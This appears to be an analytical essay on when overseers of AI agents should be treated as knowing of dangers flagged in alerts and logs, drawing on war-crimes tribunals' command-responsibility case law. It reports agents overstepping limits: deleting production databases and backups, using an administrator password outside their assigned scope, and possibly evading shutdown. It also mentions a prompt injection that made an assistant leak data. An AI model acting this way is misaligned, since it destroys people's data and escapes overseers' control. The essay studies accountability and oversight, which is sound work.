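# What a human overseer of AI agents should be deemed to know from alerts and logs

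## What overseers of AI agents see, and what it means to be deemed to know

An AI agent is software that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. Overseers rarely watch agents work. They rely on alerts, which a monitoring system sends to flag an event, and on logs, which are stored records of what an agent did and mostly go unread. When an agent does harm, an employer, a regulator or a court may have to decide whether the overseer knew of the danger and, if not, whether to judge them as if they had known. International criminal tribunals have worked on a similar question since the 1990s, in cases against commanders and civilian leaders who said they did not know what their subordinates were doing.

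Suppose a company sells appointment software to veterinary clinics and uses an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customers' databases at night. One night the agent deletes one clinic's complete treatment records, covering about 4,000 animals, along with the backup. Nine days earlier, monitoring software had posted a warning in a chat channel that the agent had used an administrator's password to delete files outside its assigned folder. Those files were only a test copy, and the deletion had no consequences. The channel had eleven members, including the team lead who oversaw the agent. The team lead could have opened the channel on any of those nine days but did not. What did the team lead know?

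On 24 April 2026, a coding agent wiped the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Nobody can step in within nine seconds, so an inquiry into a human overseer will mostly concern the days and weeks before the deletion.

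### The records an agent leaves

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and decides for itself how to complete a task. The transcript of a run contains the instruction, the command the agent issued, the result and sometimes the model's written reasoning for each turn of the loop. System logs cover the surrounding software, including timestamps, error codes, network requests and the traffic between the model and its tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, since the fault may lie in the connecting code rather than the model.

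Transcripts and system logs are not sent to anyone as a matter of course. They stay in storage until someone with access opens them, usually an engineer at the company that built the agent or the one that runs it. The clinic that lost its records would have neither the transcripts nor the logs. Both are also kept for only a limited time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers could arrange for no storage at all.

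The other obstacle is length. Dubois and colleagues describe an exercise in which agents attempted 40 security puzzles ten times each, using up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. A run that used its whole allowance would fill several long novels, and there were 400 runs. Dubois and colleagues consider it impractical to read every transcript in a large collection, and recommend sampling backed by automated scanners. Evidence of an incident can therefore go unread for months. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026 and stopped all such evaluations that day because of what it found. The earliest incidents dated from April.

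Other records, such as alerts, do go to a person. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads agents' activity and raises alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews the tool use and reasoning in each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts teams who can investigate. Smaller companies may send alerts to a pager, a ticket queue or, as in the clinic case, a shared channel.

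Approval prompts usually reach only the person at the keyboard. The agent pauses to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this was the original default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

Complaints from outside arrive at a support desk or security mailbox, so the team that runs the agent may hear of them late or in summary. They can be very important. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that could let a malicious email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after outside researchers reported it.

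### Who counts as an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. They argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. On their account, power, knowledge and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. The knowledge can be imperfect, as long as it is enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it.

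The overseers an inquiry will meet differ in how much they can control and how much they know. The person who approves single actions can refuse a command but sees little beyond it. A click on "approve" is good evidence that someone had the prompt on their screen but weak evidence that they understood it, since users accept 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes this as a sign that manual review can become habitual, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The new default lets the agent work for long stretches without asking, so many actions will have no human approver. Where there is one, the inquiry should be able to identify them. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a security standard that requires audit logs to record the approver's identity, the time, the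 details of the action and the decision.

The on-call responder is the engineer whom the system pages when something breaks. Responders can often shut an agent down within minutes, but they may know nothing about what it did last week. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by the software engineer Boris Tane to put AI agents on call first and have them page a human only when they get stuck. Tane doubts that most teams will do this, but in a team that did, the responder would hear only about problems that an agent had failed to solve and passed on.

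A team lead decides what the agent may access and who reads which channel, and is best placed to notice a pattern over several weeks. The lead in the clinic case could have withdrawn the administrator's password in a few minutes. Executives seldom see alerts; they get summaries. They control staffing, budgets and whether to deploy the agent at all, so they tend to know about a general risk rather than a particular deletion.

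*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations assign accountability in advance to roles such as system owner or approval authority, so that nobody has to identify one decisive actor afterwards. At the clinic's software supplier, eleven people were in a channel that had no owner.

Keeping good logs does not solve that problem. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires their designers to make it possible for people to oversee them effectively during use. *Agentic process evidence* stresses that logging and oversight are separate duties. Neither article settles a case like the clinic's today. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type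 of system, and that an agent does not necessarily count as high-risk. It also argues that agents widen the information gaps between the companies that supply the model, build the system and deploy it. The record that would have alarmed the team lead may therefore be on another company's servers.

### Four descriptions of the same nine days

Actual knowledge means the overseer was aware of the conduct or the risk. The team lead would have had actual knowledge after reading the warning, or after a colleague mentioned it over lunch.

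Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to a person because the information was available to them or because they should have found it out. If a reviewer concludes that a careful lead would have opened the channel within nine days, and so treats this lead as having read the warning, the reviewer is deeming the lead to know about it.

Wilful blindness is suspecting the truth and avoiding confirmation of it. Suppose the lead had heard that the agent was "doing odd things" and muted the channel so as not to learn more. Many courts would treat that as equivalent to knowing.

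Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take, and a person can be negligent without suspecting anything. A lead who set up the channel but never assigned anyone to read it may have been negligent, whatever the channel contained.

On the facts given, the lead had no actual knowledge. Whether there was wilful blindness depends on why the lead did not open the channel, which an inquiry would have to establish. That leaves constructive knowledge and negligence, which are easy to confuse because the same facts often support both. A finding of negligence criticises how the lead did the job, while a finding of constructive knowledge treats the lead as having known of the warning from the day it appeared. Everything the lead did afterwards then looks like the conduct of someone who knew that an agent was deleting files it should not touch and let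 it run for nine days. That is a much harsher description of not checking a channel, and a reviewer needs good reasons before adopting it.

### What the tribunals offer

Superior responsibility, also called command responsibility, is the liability of a commander or civilian superior for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. The superior need not have ordered or wanted the crimes. Much of the modern case law comes from two courts created by the United Nations Security Council, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda in 1994. Each prosecuted individuals for the gravest crimes of one region's conflict, and both have since closed. The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court that states founded by a 1998 treaty to try people for crimes such as genocide, crimes against humanity and war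 crimes.

In 1998 the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges in *Čelebići*, a case about a prison camp in Bosnia, derived three elements from their statute. Galand, Hunter and Utmelidze (2016), in *Command Responsibility*, a digest for practitioners, reproduce them. In plain words they are:

1. a superior-subordinate relationship;
2. a mental element: the superior either knew of a subordinate's crime, whether past or imminent, or "had reason to know" of it;
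3. a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the perpetrator.

The relationship depends on effective control, which the judges defined as a material ability to prevent or punish. A title alone does not prove it. *Superior responsibility*, a page in the case-law database of the IRMCT, which took over the tribunals' remaining work, includes a 2008 appeal about Enver Hadžihasanović, a Bosnian army commander, and a detachment that had fought alongside his troops. The appeal judges refused to conclude that he controlled the detachment just because nobody else did. A reviewer of the clinic case could likewise treat the lead as the agent's overseer because the lead could cut off the agent's access, not because everyone else ignored the agent.

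The courts word the mental element differently, and lawyers have argued for years over how much the tribunals' "had reason to know" differs from the ICC's "should have known". The measures required of a superior are less contentious. The tribunals treated what was necessary and reasonable as a matter of evidence, to be judged case by case, and accepted that a superior could meet the duty to punish by reporting the matter to the competent authorities. The ICC's statute also requires that the crimes resulted from the superior's failure to exercise control properly.

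This material is worth borrowing from because it contains many reasoned decisions on what a supervisor should have gathered from incomplete reports. In the case of Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison, the judges asked whether the information available to him, taken as a whole, was alarming enough to alert him to the risk of murders inside it. They held that he should at least have investigated. The same question can be asked about someone who oversees AI agents through a channel full of alerts.

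Command responsibility is still criminal law about atrocities. The subordinates were human beings who killed, tortured or plundered, their superiors faced prison, and prosecutors had to prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. It is disputed whether any of the doctrine can extend to software. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* that courts should recognise "digital subordinates" in war, but no court is known to have applied the doctrine to someone overseeing a civilian AI agent.

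Nor is the doctrine tidy on its home ground. Galand and colleagues call the case law detailed and "occasionally contradictory". Fellmeth and Crawford (2022), in *"Reason to know" in the international law of command responsibility*, were troubled by an Australian Defence Force report on Afghanistan, which had concluded that commanders' failure to look into suspicious behaviour by their subordinates did not warrant further investigation. A workplace inquiry has better reason to borrow the tribunals' way of dividing up the problem than their verdicts. For an overseer of AI agents, the questions would run in this order:

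1. What could this person have stopped? Someone who could not pause the agent, narrow its access or pass the matter to someone who could drops out here, whatever they had read.
2. When was the last moment at which acting would have prevented the harm? Anything that came to light later is hindsight. In the clinic case the moment is Thursday evening, before the nightly run.
3. What did the person actually know by then, and did they avoid learning more?
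4. Which alerts, logs and complaints could they have opened, and was anything in them alarming enough to call for inquiry?
5. Would a competent person in that post have come across the item and understood it, given the number of other alerts and the state of the logs?
6. If so, what should they have done next, and what did they do?
7. If nothing gave a warning, should someone have been looking anyway, and whose job was it?

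## What international tribunals mean by "reason to know"

Suppose the company that sells appointment software to veterinary clinics had never installed a monitor. Its agent would still have deleted the test files, but there would have been no warning for the team lead to leave unread. It would be odd for an inquiry to judge that lead less harshly than one who set up a monitor and then neglected it, but it would also be odd to treat someone as having known about a warning that never existed.

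International judges have struggled with this difficulty since 1945. Some have held that a superior who fails to find out what subordinates are doing can be guilty in respect of their crimes. Others have insisted that a superior is guilty only if information was available and the superior did not act on it. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda settled on this narrower view as the meaning of "had reason to know". Some ICC judges have read that court's "should have known" standard for military commanders as including a duty to seek out information.

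### The post-war trials

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's 14th Army Group in the Philippines from October 1944 until September 1945. His troops murdered and raped throughout that period, and a United States military commission tried him for failing to stop them. Appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) discussed his trial in their judgment in the *Čelebići* prison-camp case, ICTY's *Prosecutor v Zejnil Delalic, Zdravko Mucic, Hazim Delic and Esad Landžo* (2001). They recalled that the commission had thought it "absurd" to call a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. But the commission considered that a commander could be criminally liable if such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt "to discover and control" them.

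The ICTY judges gave the most weight to the scale of the crimes, which they thought gave Yamashita a reason to investigate, and less to the words "to discover", which suggest a duty to find out. They doubted that he and his staff could have stayed ignorant of atrocities so widespread and prolonged. Fellmeth and Crawford similarly note in *"Reason to know" in the international law of command responsibility*, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, that the commission never found direct evidence that Yamashita knew. It attributed knowledge to him because the crimes were so open and systematic, and so close to where he was.

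The United Nations War Crimes Commission, which published reports on the post-war trials, was less sure what the case had established. It thought the scale of the crimes might show that Yamashita knew of them, or might show that he had failed in a duty to find out how his troops behaved. It concluded that the law on the point awaited "further elucidation and consolidation".

Other courts of the period stated a duty to know more bluntly. One American tribunal said that a commander of occupied territory who fails to obtain complete information is guilty of dereliction of duty. Another told Karl Mummenthey, an SS officer who managed businesses that used concentration-camp labour, that "It was his duty to know." A court that tried the industrialist Hermann Roechling found that he had a duty to stay informed about the treatment of deported workers.

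The ICTY judges examined what information each of these men had. The commander, Wilhelm List, had received reports of the crimes. Mummenthey's judges had already found that he knew what was happening. Roechling had inspected his own plants, where he could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms. Every court that mentioned a duty to know had also found that the accused was on notice. The ICTY judges therefore concluded that customary law (the law that grows out of states' consistent practice) contained no general duty to know that, if breached, would make a superior responsible for subordinates' crimes.

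That is a fair reading of the cases, but none of those courts had to decide how to treat a superior who had received no warning because he never looked. Some of the language from Tokyo also supports the opposite view. The Case Matrix Network, which compiles international criminal case law for practitioners, quotes the main Tokyo tribunal as refusing to excuse officials who lacked knowledge only through "negligence or supineness". The tribunal that tried Admiral Soemu Toyoda asked whether he should have learned of the atrocities "by the exercise of ordinary diligence", but it acquitted him, so this was not a conviction for failing to look either.

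States took up the question again in 1977, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 86(2), superiors do not escape responsibility if they knew of a breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that one was happening or about to happen. The ICTY judges treated this as a needed clarification of the law, and agreed with the trial judges that the drafting conference had rejected an overly broad "should have known" test. Fellmeth and Crawford are more cautious, because the published debates do not explain why the drafters changed the original "should have known" wording. The United States had proposed "should reasonably have known", and Fellmeth and Crawford think one can only guess why the drafters introduced the word "information".

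### Why the ICTY rejected a duty to know

Two panels of ICTY trial judges drew opposite conclusions from this history. In 1998 the *Čelebići* trial judges held that a superior could be criminally responsible only if specific information pointing to a need for investigation was in fact available. In March 2000 the judges who tried Tihomir Blaškić, the Croat commander in central Bosnia, decided that the 1977 Protocol had not narrowed the law in that way. They held that a commander who exercised due diligence and still knew nothing had a defence, but that one whose ignorance was "the result of negligence in the discharge of his duties" had reason to know.

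The prosecution asked for the same rule in the *Čelebići* appeal, arguing that a superior has reason to know either when warning information reaches them or when they lack it because they seriously neglected their duty to obtain it. The appeal judges refused. They noted that the provision they were applying makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes, and does not make neglecting to acquire knowledge a separate offence. They reasoned that criminal liability for every failure to stay informed would come close to liability for negligence, or for no fault at all. A commander who does not set up a monitoring system may have committed a disciplinary offence under military law, but is not necessarily criminally liable.

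The ruling is less lenient toward inattentive superiors than it sounds. The judges were willing to presume knowledge where a superior had the means to find out and "deliberately refrained from doing so". They also held that information counts once it has been provided or is available, even if the superior has not read it. The tribunals decided case by case how alarming the information had to be.

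Appeal judges at the Rwanda tribunal adopted the same position in July 2002, in the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a mayor. The trial judges had added criminal negligence to knowledge and reason to know as a basis of liability. In the official extracts on IRMCT's page *Had reason to know standard*, the appeal judges called this an error of law and thought it "both unnecessary and unfair" to hold someone responsible on a basis that international criminal law had not clearly defined. They admitted that the line between a crime and a disciplinary offence is hard to draw in the abstract, and they did not try to draw it. They advised trial judges to stop describing superior responsibility in terms of negligence.

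In Blaškić's appeal, ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (2004), the prosecution conceded that the trial judges had been wrong to the extent that they read "should have known" into "had reason to know", but maintained that no finding against him rested on that reading alone. The appeal judges held that *Čelebići* had settled the meaning of "had reason to know" and corrected the trial judgment accordingly. They also endorsed the Rwanda judges' warning about the word "negligence".

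Dropping the word "negligence" does not remove the idea, however. Under *Čelebići*, a commander who carelessly leaves an alarming report unopened has reason to know, and most people would call that carelessness negligence. The appeal judges excluded liability only for carelessness about whether any reports exist. Among overseers of AI agents, that rule would distinguish a team lead who ignores a warning channel from an executive who never paid for one.

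Later ICTY judgments disagreed about whether an unopened report gives a superior reason to know. The Case Matrix Network quotes the trial judgment of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, in which the judges required "factual awareness" of information that should have led him to find out more. They feared that without this requirement the law would move towards liability without fault. The appeal judges in the case of Nikola Šainović, a Yugoslav deputy prime minister, held that it was enough for the information to be available, even if the accused had never looked at it. They added that the duty to investigate begins only when such a warning becomes available. The *Šainović* ruling is closer to *Čelebići* and, because it was made on appeal, outranks the *Orić* trial judgment. But the risk of liability without fault is real, and it grows when the "available" information is a server full of logs.

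### What the ICC's treaty requires

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, military commanders and people who effectively act as commanders are responsible if they knew, or in the circumstances "should have known", that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes. For other superiors, who in practice are mostly civilians, Case Matrix Network's *M.7. The perpetrator either knew or consciously disregarded information* says that they must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

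Most ICC crimes require both intent and knowledge, and Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* (2016) treats the "should have known" test for commanders as an exception. The treaty partly compensates for this lower standard by requiring that the commander's failure of control caused the crimes. Fellmeth and Crawford conclude that a negligent commander who could not have prevented the crime is not liable under Article 28. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals did not require this causal link.

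Judges of the International Criminal Court interpreted the commander's test in 2009, when they confirmed charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had fought in the Central African Republic. They held that "should have known" covers a superior who was merely negligent in failing to acquire knowledge. It requires "more of an active duty" to find out what the troops are doing and to inquire, whether or not information about the crime was available at the time. The judges relied on the treaty's drafting history, which they thought showed an intention to be stricter with commanders than with other superiors. They said "had reason to know" was a different standard, but they found the older tribunals' indicators useful.

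This is the clearest judicial support for a duty to look before any warning arrives, but it is weak authority. A confirmation decision settles only whether a case should go to trial. The judges also found grounds to believe that Bemba had actually known of the crimes, so the result did not depend on what "should have known" means. A commentary published by International Justice Monitor, a website that followed the trial, criticized the judges for relying on the *Blaškić* trial judgment, including a paragraph that the ICTY's appeal judges had rejected five years earlier, without mentioning the rejection. According to the commentary, the mistake was serious enough to cast suspicion on all their arguments about how Bemba's knowledge was established.

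The mistake is embarrassing, but it may not invalidate the interpretation. The ICTY's appeal judges had rejected the paragraph as an account of "had reason to know", without deciding what "should have known" means in a different treaty. The prosecution's concession in *Blaškić* makes sense only if the two phrases differ in meaning.

Later rulings in the case did not settle the matter. The trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016 on the basis that he actually knew of the crimes. His lawyers argued in *Prosecutor v Jean Pierre Bemba Gombo Appellant Brief* (2016) that the judges had confused actual knowledge with the "should have known" standard. The appeals chamber of the International Criminal Court (2018) reversed the conviction on other grounds, with two judges dissenting. A separate opinion published with that judgment argues that "known" and "should have known" are fundamentally different,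 and that the findings about Bemba's knowledge were imprecise and lacked enough evidence.

According to the International Criminal Court's summary of the majority's reasoning, judges must assess a commander's measures in light of which crimes he or she knew or should have known about, "and at what point in time". A reviewer who finds that an overseer should have known must therefore also determine the date by which the overseer should have known. In the clinic case, a lead who should have checked the channel weekly would have had at most nine days' warning, and perhaps only two.

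### Should neglect count as knowledge?

The case for the ICTY's narrower rule starts from fair warning, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what the criminal law forbids. Blaškić's lawyers argued that the trial judges had in effect invented offences such as "negligent murder", which did not exist in international law. The Rwanda appeal judges made a similar point when they objected to a basis of liability that nobody had clearly defined. A duty to keep oneself informed is also vague. A commander with 5,000 troops could always have read one more report or visited one more post, and after a massacre it will seem obvious which report or post mattered.

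Defenders of the narrower rule also appeal to the principle that guilt is personal. Murder and torture are crimes of intent, and it is hard to justify linking someone to them because of poor administration. The difficulty is clearest with genocide, which requires an intention to destroy a group. The ICTY judges who tried Radoslav Brđanin, a Bosnian Serb politician, saw no reason why a superior could not be guilty of genocide under these rules, because superiors associate themselves with the crime "through the deliberate failure to carry out their duty". That may justify convicting a superior who chose to let things happen, but it doesn't justify convicting one who was merely disorganised.

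One reply is that the superior is held responsible for a different wrong. Fellmeth and Crawford quote the appeal judges in the case of Milorad Krnojelac, the prison director. The judges insisted that he was charged with failing to exercise control, not with his subordinates' crimes. A negligence standard is easier to accept on that view. But the verdict still associates the superior with the murders, and the public is unlikely to notice the distinction.

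The case for a wider rule is that the narrow one rewards ignorance. If liability depends on the information available to superiors, they can reduce their risk of conviction by making sure that little of it reaches them. The *Čelebići* judges made an exception for deliberate avoidance, but that is difficult to prove, and many superiors remain ignorant only because finding out is tedious and tends to create work. Fellmeth and Crawford criticise the legal scholar Guénaël Mettraux for a reading on which commanders are liable only if they have verified proof of a potential crime and consciously choose not to act. They object that this excuses both "total neglect of supervision" and wilful blindness.

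Fellmeth and Crawford's main example is the Australian inquiry into killings by special forces in Afghanistan. *"Reason to Know" in the Law of Command Responsibility* (2022), a short companion to the article, recounts how soldiers wrote reports in "boilerplate terms" that did not accurately describe what had happened, partly to avoid attracting headquarters' interest. Commanders had also heard Afghans' complaints of war crimes and were inclined to disbelieve them. Officers who rely on reports from below will learn little in such a system, and a rule based on what they received will tend to protect them. An executive who sees only a weekly count of successfully completed agent runs is in a similar position.

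Fellmeth and Crawford try to reconcile the two phrases. In their view, commanders should have known of a crime when they had reason to know of it, and they have reason to know when ordinary supervision "produces information that would alert a reasonable person". This definition is attractive, but "produces" is ambiguous. If it includes information that ordinary supervision would have produced if the commander had supervised, then a commander who never supervised is liable and the *Čelebići* appeal was wrong. If it includes only information that actually turned up, that commander is not liable. Their criticism of Mettraux suggests that they mean the first reading. Yet they also accept that someone who merely fails to supervise deserves a lighter punishment than someone who knowingly tolerates crimes, if the failure should be criminal at all.

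Even the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose work on these rules carries great weight, is unclear. According to its factsheet *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a superior "who fails to keep himself informed can also be held responsible". But the factsheet also cites the ICRC's own rule of customary law, which uses the ICTY's wording, "knew, or had reason to know".

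Both sides' arguments are weaker when applied to an inquiry into an AI agent. Fair warning and personal guilt are weighty objections when the verdict concerns murder and the penalty is decades in prison, but less so when an employer finds that someone did a job badly. An employer or regulator can also find neglect without treating the person as having known. The ICTY could leave a neglectful commander to military discipline, but nobody outside a software company may have the power to discipline its managers. If the inquiry considers only what the overseer had received, a company that monitors nothing will have very little to answer for.

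### The clinic case under each test

The differences are easier to see in three versions of the same case. In each, the agent makes its test deletion nine days before it destroys the clinic's records, and the team lead could have withdrawn the agent's password at any time. In the original version, a monitor posts a warning that the lead never reads. In the second, there is no monitor, but a stored log records the test deletion in plain English, and the lead could have opened it in five minutes. In the third, the company keeps no logs.

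The answers assume that the first deletion was alarming enough to call for inquiry. They apply the tests only by analogy.

| Would the lead meet the mental element? | Warning posted but unread | No warning, readable log | No log kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blaškić* trial, 2000: ignorance through negligence is no defence (rejected on appeal) | Yes, if a diligent lead would have read the channel | Yes, if a diligent lead would have reviewed the log | Yes, if a diligent lead would have kept one |
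| *Čelebići* appeal, 2001: warning information was available | Yes | Unclear: the log was within reach, but nothing pointed to it | No, unless the lead avoided logging so as not to know |
| *Orić* trial, 2006: awareness of information that called for more | No, unless the lead knew there was a warning | No | No |
| ICC test for commanders, as the *Bemba* judges read it in 2009 | Yes, if keeping informed meant reading the channel | Probably, if it meant reviewing logs | Probably, if it meant keeping them |
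| ICC test for civilian superiors | No, unless the lead grasped what the warning was about and ignored it | No | No |

The *Blaškić* and *Bemba* rows are almost the same, as expected, since the *Bemba* judges found support in *Blaškić*. In both, the answer depends on what a diligent lead would have done, so a reviewer has to say how often a lead should read the channel or sample the logs, and defend that figure against the suspicion that it came from hindsight.

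The stored log is the hardest case under *Čelebići*. A faithful reading of the judgment seems to require asking whether anything had brought the log to the lead's attention, or whether reading it was part of the lead's ordinary work. If neither is true, a log entry looks more like something the lead failed to discover than something the lead had. Taken literally, the judges' word "available" would cover any record the lead had permission to open, so a lead with access to two years of transcripts would have reason to know everything alarming in them. No one could meet that standard. The judges had in mind things such as reports addressed to a commander and information about the character of the troops. They also used the phrase "in the possession of" and required an assessment of the superior's specific situation.

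The last column shows that *Čelebići* creates a perverse incentive, because a lead at a company that keeps no logs is safer than one at a company that keeps them and posts warnings. The *Bemba* reading removes that advantage but makes proof difficult, because nobody can show what a missing log would have contained. Under the ICC's causal requirement, a reviewer would need some reason to think that a log would have existed in time, that someone would have read it, and that the reader would have withdrawn the password before the second deletion.

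### Which test suits a civilian

Most people who oversee AI agents are civilians, so the nearest analogy in the ICC's treaty is the bottom row. Its test is also the hardest for an accuser to meet. The superior must have been aware of information that pointed clearly to the wrongdoing and disregarded it. A reviewer who applies "should have known" to a team lead at a software company is using the rule that the treaty reserves for military commanders.

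The *Bemba* judges thought that the nature of a commander's responsibility justified the harsher rule. ICTY trial judges had already given a more practical reason for treating the two groups differently. An army usually has established reporting and monitoring systems, which make it easier to prove that a commander actually knew, so in *Naletilić and Martinović* they expected more proof against civilian superiors and informal commanders.

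That reasoning only partly fits AI overseers. A team lead at a small software company may have a fuller record of what an agent did last night than any general had of his troops. But a general had staff officers who read reports and passed on the important ones. Many team leads have only a chat channel, and nobody is assigned to read the records and tell them what matters.

The older tribunals did not adopt a separate test for civilians either. The *Čelebići* appeal judges left open whether civilian and military superiors face identical requirements, but in practice judges applied "reason to know" to both. The IRMCT's extracts include the Rwanda tribunal's 2007 appeal judgment on Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the radio station RTLM. He had argued that he needed direct personal knowledge of what its journalists were broadcasting. The appeal judges rejected this and found that he had at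 least reason to know of a significant risk that they would incite serious crimes. Nahimana was a civilian in charge of more output than one person could follow, so his position was closer to an AI overseer's than most commanders' positions were.

A reasonable compromise is to use different tests for different findings. This is a proposal, not a statement of law. A reviewer should apply the ICC's test for civilians before treating an overseer as having known of the danger and let it continue. To decide whether the overseer did the job properly, the reviewer can ask what the overseer should have known, and call any failure negligence.

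The civilian test has a gap when someone deliberately avoids finding out. The lead imagined earlier heard that the agent was "doing odd things" and muted the channel. The *Čelebići* judges would probably have presumed knowledge, because the lead had the means to find out and deliberately refrained. Under the ICC's wording, the same lead might escape responsibility, because a vague rumour does not "clearly indicate" anything. A workplace reviewer has no reason to copy that result, and should treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge whichever test applies in other cases.

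On the original facts, the lead did not knowingly disregard anything and so would not count as having known. The most useful evidence may be on the lead's phone. If it displayed the first line of the warning, with the words "administrator's password" and "deleted", and the lead swiped it away, the lead could count as having known.

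## Whether rules for commanders can apply to people overseeing software

Even a team lead who had read the warning and ignored it would not be guilty under the tribunals' rules, because those rules hold superiors responsible for crimes their subordinates commit, and a program destroyed the clinic's records. Applying the rules to software requires explaining who counts as the program's superior, what replaces the subordinate's crime, and how a person could "punish" a program. The knowledge element needs less adaptation because it concerns the superior, who is still human. The control requirement also carries over fairly well. The requirement that a subordinate commit a crime does not, although lawyers writing about war have tried to adapt it.

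### Who has effective control over an agent

Effective control, the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, has to be proved from the facts. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) lists the signs that the ICC's trial judges considered in *Bemba*, including whether a commander could issue orders and get them followed, withdraw units, replace or discipline people, and control weapons and money. Ignored orders, a weak chain of command or obstructive intermediaries were evidence against effective control.

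Most of these signs have a counterpart in software. An overseer may be able to change an agent's instructions, narrow its permissions, pause it or replace the underlying model. Buchan and Tsagourias reach a similar conclusion about autonomous cyber weapons, which can choose their own targets after launch. They compare such a weapon to a soldier because both make decisions within limits set by a system of command, though the commander controls the weapon by technical means. Whether that control is effective depends on the weapon's design and on whether the commander can override the weapon in practice.

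Sometimes nobody can control software once it is running. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, ran on a network with no internet connection, so its operators could not communicate with it once it was inside. Agents on a company's own servers are easier to reach, but they can act too fast for anyone to stop them, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Buchan and Tsagourias respond that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon where they cannot control it. That is a good answer, but it shifts attention from the person on duty to whoever approved the deployment.

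In the clinic case, several people had some power over the agent before the second deletion. In the table, the supplier is assumed to have bought the agent from another company, which built it on a third company's model.

| Person | What they could have done | Effective control? |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist at the clinic | Phone the supplier | No |
| On-call responder | Stop the agent during a shift | Yes, though nothing prompted them to use it |
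| Team lead | Withdraw the password, pause the agent, assign someone to the channel | Yes |
| Executive at the supplier | Order any of this, or end the deployment | Yes, through other people |
| Engineer at the company that built the agent | Send an update or disable the agent remotely | Only if the contract and the software allowed it |
| Staff at the company that runs the model | Suspend the supplier's account | Arguably, but only by cutting off the whole service |

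Whether developers belong on this list is contentious. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon, because courts have consistently held that influence, however strong, is not control. They make a rare exception for a programmer who shares command of an operation. But a weapon's maker may have no access to it after delivery, whereas a company that hosts a model can often suspend a customer's access within minutes. That power looks much more like a material ability to prevent harm. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the model's provider and the agent's provider may be different legal entities with different obligations. An inquiry may need to examine how much control each had.

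Buchan and Tsagourias would also excuse a commander whose weapon goes "rogue" and pursues a goal outside the framework of command. In their view, a weapon that carries out an order in an unexpected way stays within that framework. This distinction works poorly for civilian agents. Engineers could disagree about whether the clinic's agent was doing its job badly or had abandoned it, and the answer would not affect whether the lead could have withdrawn the password. When soldiers disobey, it suggests their commander has lost control, because commanders work mainly through orders. But someone who can shut a program down still controls it when it ignores instructions, at least until it finds a way around the shutdown.

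International courts have also required that a commander had control at the time of the crime, and have refused to hold a new commander responsible for crimes that troops committed under the previous one. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with that case law, and argue that a successor who learns of past crimes involving a weapon should have it reassessed, reprogrammed or decommissioned. The disagreement matters less for AI agents, because the concern is usually the next incident. If the clinic's supplier had appointed a new lead on the eighth day, that person would have been too late to prevent the test deletion but could still have prevented the loss of the records.

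As a rule of thumb, overseers should therefore be deemed to know about a problem only if they had the power to stop the agent or to escalate. One reason, given in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), is that people whom an organisation holds accountable need discretion to act as well as an aversion to punishment. The power must also be usable. A responder with a stop button has only nominal control if a manager has promised to dismiss the next person who halts a night run without proof of a fault. An overseer who could only escalate should face criticism only for failing to do so.

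### What takes the place of the crime

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. If an agent has no mind in the relevant sense, it commits no such crime, so there is none for a superior to answer for.

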